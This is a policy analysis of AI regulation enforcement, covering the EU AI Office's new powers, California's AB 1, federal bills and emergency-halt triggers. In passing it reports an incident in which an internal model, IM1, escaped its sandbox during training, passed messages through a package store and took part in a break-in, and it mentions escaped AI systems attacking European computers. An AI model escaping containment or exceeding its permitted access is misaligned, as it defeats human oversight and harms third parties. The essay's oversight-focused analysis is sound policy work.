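The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year. According to Yicai, on 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and require access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

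The first three articles work roughly as a sequence. The Office starts by asking questions. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

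The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing an information request. This power matters especially for training records, because without it a developer could hide a serious breach by refusing to respond, without being fined.

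Article 93 does not mention halting a training run. The Commission could argue that a pause is one way to reduce a risk, but it would first need an evaluation, and a 60-day run might finish before the Office had completed one. A developer that never meant to sell its model could also dispute whether the Act covered it, as OpenAI might have done with IM1, the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

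### The first requests for information

The AI Office used Article 91 within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September, but that was the day the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing. The same site reports more than thirty recipients. That number is less certain than the date, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies when she told Euractiv about the requests (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

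Some questions covered security and the risks of the most advanced models, and developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra ones about their duties under Article 55. Others covered copyright and transparency. TIC's en la Web reports that these were aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training content. So training was among the first things the Office asked about, at least formally.

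The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, a few weeks before the new powers took effect. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so Benifei may have been mistaken, or the notice may have come after the post.

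The Commission then took a harder tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over actual incidents. By 12 October the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' risks, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

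*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked companies how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions, but the companies are counting their own incidents. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to check such answers, for example on computing use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

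This work needs staff, and the unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If more than thirty developers received requests, that is about one person for each. The ratio looks better for the most capable models, because the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice expected its safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. That would leave two to seven staff for each. Even seven people could not read much of a training record, given that the Hugging Face investigators struggled with the transcripts of a single incident. The Office also relies on tips and has opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and businesses that build on other companies' models.

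### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

No American state has comparable powers yet. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the most advanced models, but AEI describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would rewrite SB 53 and add much stronger enforcement.

AB 1 would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present threshold. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill's strongest requirements would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Because this test uses spending instead of revenue, a well-funded laboratory would no longer be exempt from the fuller duties just because it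 sells nothing.

Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and again before release. Mowshowitz notes that recursive self-improvement would now count as a catastrophic risk. The state would assign embedded evaluators to the large developers, so it would have to find enough qualified people without ties to the industry.

The bill would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control like that seen in summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers couldn't explain much within an hour, but officials could learn from the report whom to warn.

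Faster reporting would have helped only a little in July, because OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that the intrusion was contained. There was a better chance to warn the state in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity. California would have heard about the problem then, six weeks before the break-in, if the new definition covers a sandbox escape that harms nobody, but not if it requires an outside victim.

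AB 1 would let the California Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the orders are meant to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. Newsweek reports that an order could suspend a model's training, use or release. If that is right, California would have a power over training that the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly provide.

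However, the bill leaves a gap because the state could halt a training run, but the developer would owe no risk assessment until it wanted to use the model. Evidence for a halt would have to come from the embedded evaluators, an incident report or an employee, and a smaller developer above the compute threshold might have no evaluator at all. When the assessment is due also depends on what counts as "internal use". IM1 was running as an agent with software tools while still in reinforcement learning, so an assessment due only after training would have come after the first escapes.

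Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of AB 1 and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Mowshowitz expects the bill to pass in similar form once its authors fix some technical problems. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) describes a push for quick action, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that new California laws usually take effect the following January. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to make it urgent.

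Besides SB 53, according to Moses, California has enacted SB 813, which provides for state-approved auditors that developers may hire, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit.

### Federal proposals and state law

Congress has several competing proposals, none of which is law. They differ on what a federal agency could stop and on whether states could keep stricter rules.

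| Proposal | Status | Main powers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Updated in November 2026 | New Office of AI Security; penalties for near misses | Sets a minimum |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released on 19 November | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Sets a minimum; states may go further |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | Power to block a release; companies may go to court | Overrides them |
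| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | A federal framework | Overrides those on model development for three years |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, describes the FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals. The FRONTIER update would reportedly guarantee independent verifiers access inside the companies and require reports of deception by models. That would give officials much better information about training, even if they had no power to stop it. The SAFE AI outline refers to stopping "dangerous models", which could include a model in training, though the final wording would have to make that clear.

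*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Senate draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could then block the release of a model it judged unsafe. That power would not have applied to IM1, which OpenAI never planned to release. The duty to design safely might cover training decisions, but a court would usually examine those after something had gone wrong.

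John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led those talks. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, as Uuk reports, so Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January.

Overriding state law affects training rules more than rules on use. The Great American AI Act draft would suspend state laws that specifically regulate model development. California could still forbid an employer to discriminate through a hiring tool, but it might not be able to require a record of how the developer trained the underlying model. Supporters of a national rule have a reasonable case, because a developer can't train the same model one way for Illinois and another for Texas. The case is much weaker if Congress removes the states' rules without giving a federal agency similar powers. A three-year suspension is also long for this field, since the most capable models of December 2023 would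 be of little commercial interest now.

A federal minimum avoids such a gap but leaves companies with several sets of rules. California and New York, for example, have different reporting deadlines. Bureau of AI suggests that this arrangement can work only if evidence prepared for one authority also satisfies another.

Another draft, the bill that David Sacks attributed to Anthropic, has the same compute threshold as AB 1. A federal law with that threshold could replace California's without dropping any models from coverage, provided its powers were as strong.

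### Emergency powers without clear triggers

Emergency powers are useful only if officials can recognise an emergency. Bureau of AI objects that California's recommendations refer only to an "emergency" and the SAFE AI outline to a "serious and immediate danger", and that neither phrase specifies what evidence an official would need. The official would have to decide under pressure, probably with incomplete information from the company. A vague power is also easier to abuse, for example to issue an order against a company because it has displeased the governor.

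Vagueness about what triggers action has some merit, because a law that allowed action only after listed events might not cover the next unusual incident. Nobody writing such a list in early 2026 would have thought to include agents passing messages through a package store.

A statute could list observable events, such as a model reaching a network outside its sandbox or using stolen credentials, that would let the regulator halt the run for up to 72 hours. To halt a run for longer, or for a reason not on the list, the regulator would have to persuade a judge that the danger was serious. A 72-hour halt would cost about $2.5 million for the example run, which is tolerable for a single false alarm, though repeated ones would cost much more.

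Under that rule, OpenAI's training could have stopped in late May, but only if the company had recognised the escape and reported it. Any trigger has this weakness, because a company that expects a report to halt its work has a reason to avoid investigating closely or to describe an escape as a network fault. The penalty for concealment has to be higher than the cost of the halt, and SB 53's maximum of $1 million is too low.

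Companies should also practise shutdowns. Bureau of AI advises them to work out how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would stop working. If an order withdrew the model behind the hiring tool, the supermarket would need recruiters ready to read applications. Investigators could not query IM1 after OpenAI shut it down, so the order should also require the developer to keep the model and its logs available for investigation.

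### One regulator or several?

A single regulator can pool scarce expertise. Few people can read scoring code or judge a training record, and companies with billions of dollars compete to hire them. If New York, Illinois and California each employed a dozen, all three might have too few for a serious investigation. Developers would also have to reveal their secrets to three offices, any of which might leak them.

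Several regulators can correct each other's mistakes. If one depends too much on the companies it oversees or comes under political pressure, another can still act. In the United States, state governments acted first while Congress negotiated. Specialists also have an advantage in regulating how AI is used, since a labour inspector knows more about unfair hiring than an expert in reinforcement learning does.

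The EU divides the work roughly by stage. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities will supervise most high-risk uses, including hiring. This seems the best division in principle, but it depends on both the AI Office and the national authorities doing their part. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025. If a hiring tool starts rejecting older applicants because its underlying model changed, a national inspector will have to find the right person at the AI Office, who will then have to get an answer from the model's developer.

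In the United States, Senate negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. A federal body could do the technical work on training, while states kept the right to see its findings and to act if the federal body did not. Companies would file one report per incident, which would go to every authority with jurisdiction. California would give up some independence under this plan, so it would have good reason to refuse until the federal body had staff.

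### Training that moves abroad

A regulator can enter a building only within its territory, so the European Commission can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas. The EU relies mainly on controlling access to its market. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. If an American developer refuses to hand over its training records, the Commission can fine it or keep its model out of the EU.

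Regulators can put strong pressure on a company that wants European customers by threatening to bar it from the market. This threat is weak against a company that trains a model for its own use or gives up the European market, even though its model can still do damage in Europe. According to the open letter to EU leaders, AI systems that escaped control in 2026 attacked European computer systems.

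California has a different advantage, because several leading developers are based there. An emergency order to a company could require it to stop a training run on rented chips in another state. Courts would probably have to decide how far such an order reaches. A company could also move its headquarters, but that would be expensive because its researchers would have to move too, and it would still want to sell to Californians.

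International agreement would make relocation less useful. The EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, G20 and United Nations. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. After talks in Shenzhen the same month, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in December.

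Opponents of strict rules argue that a halt in one country lets developers elsewhere catch up. This is a serious objection to long halts and caps on research, which could make a company lose its lead, but not to record-keeping, which is so cheap that no company would move to another country to avoid it.
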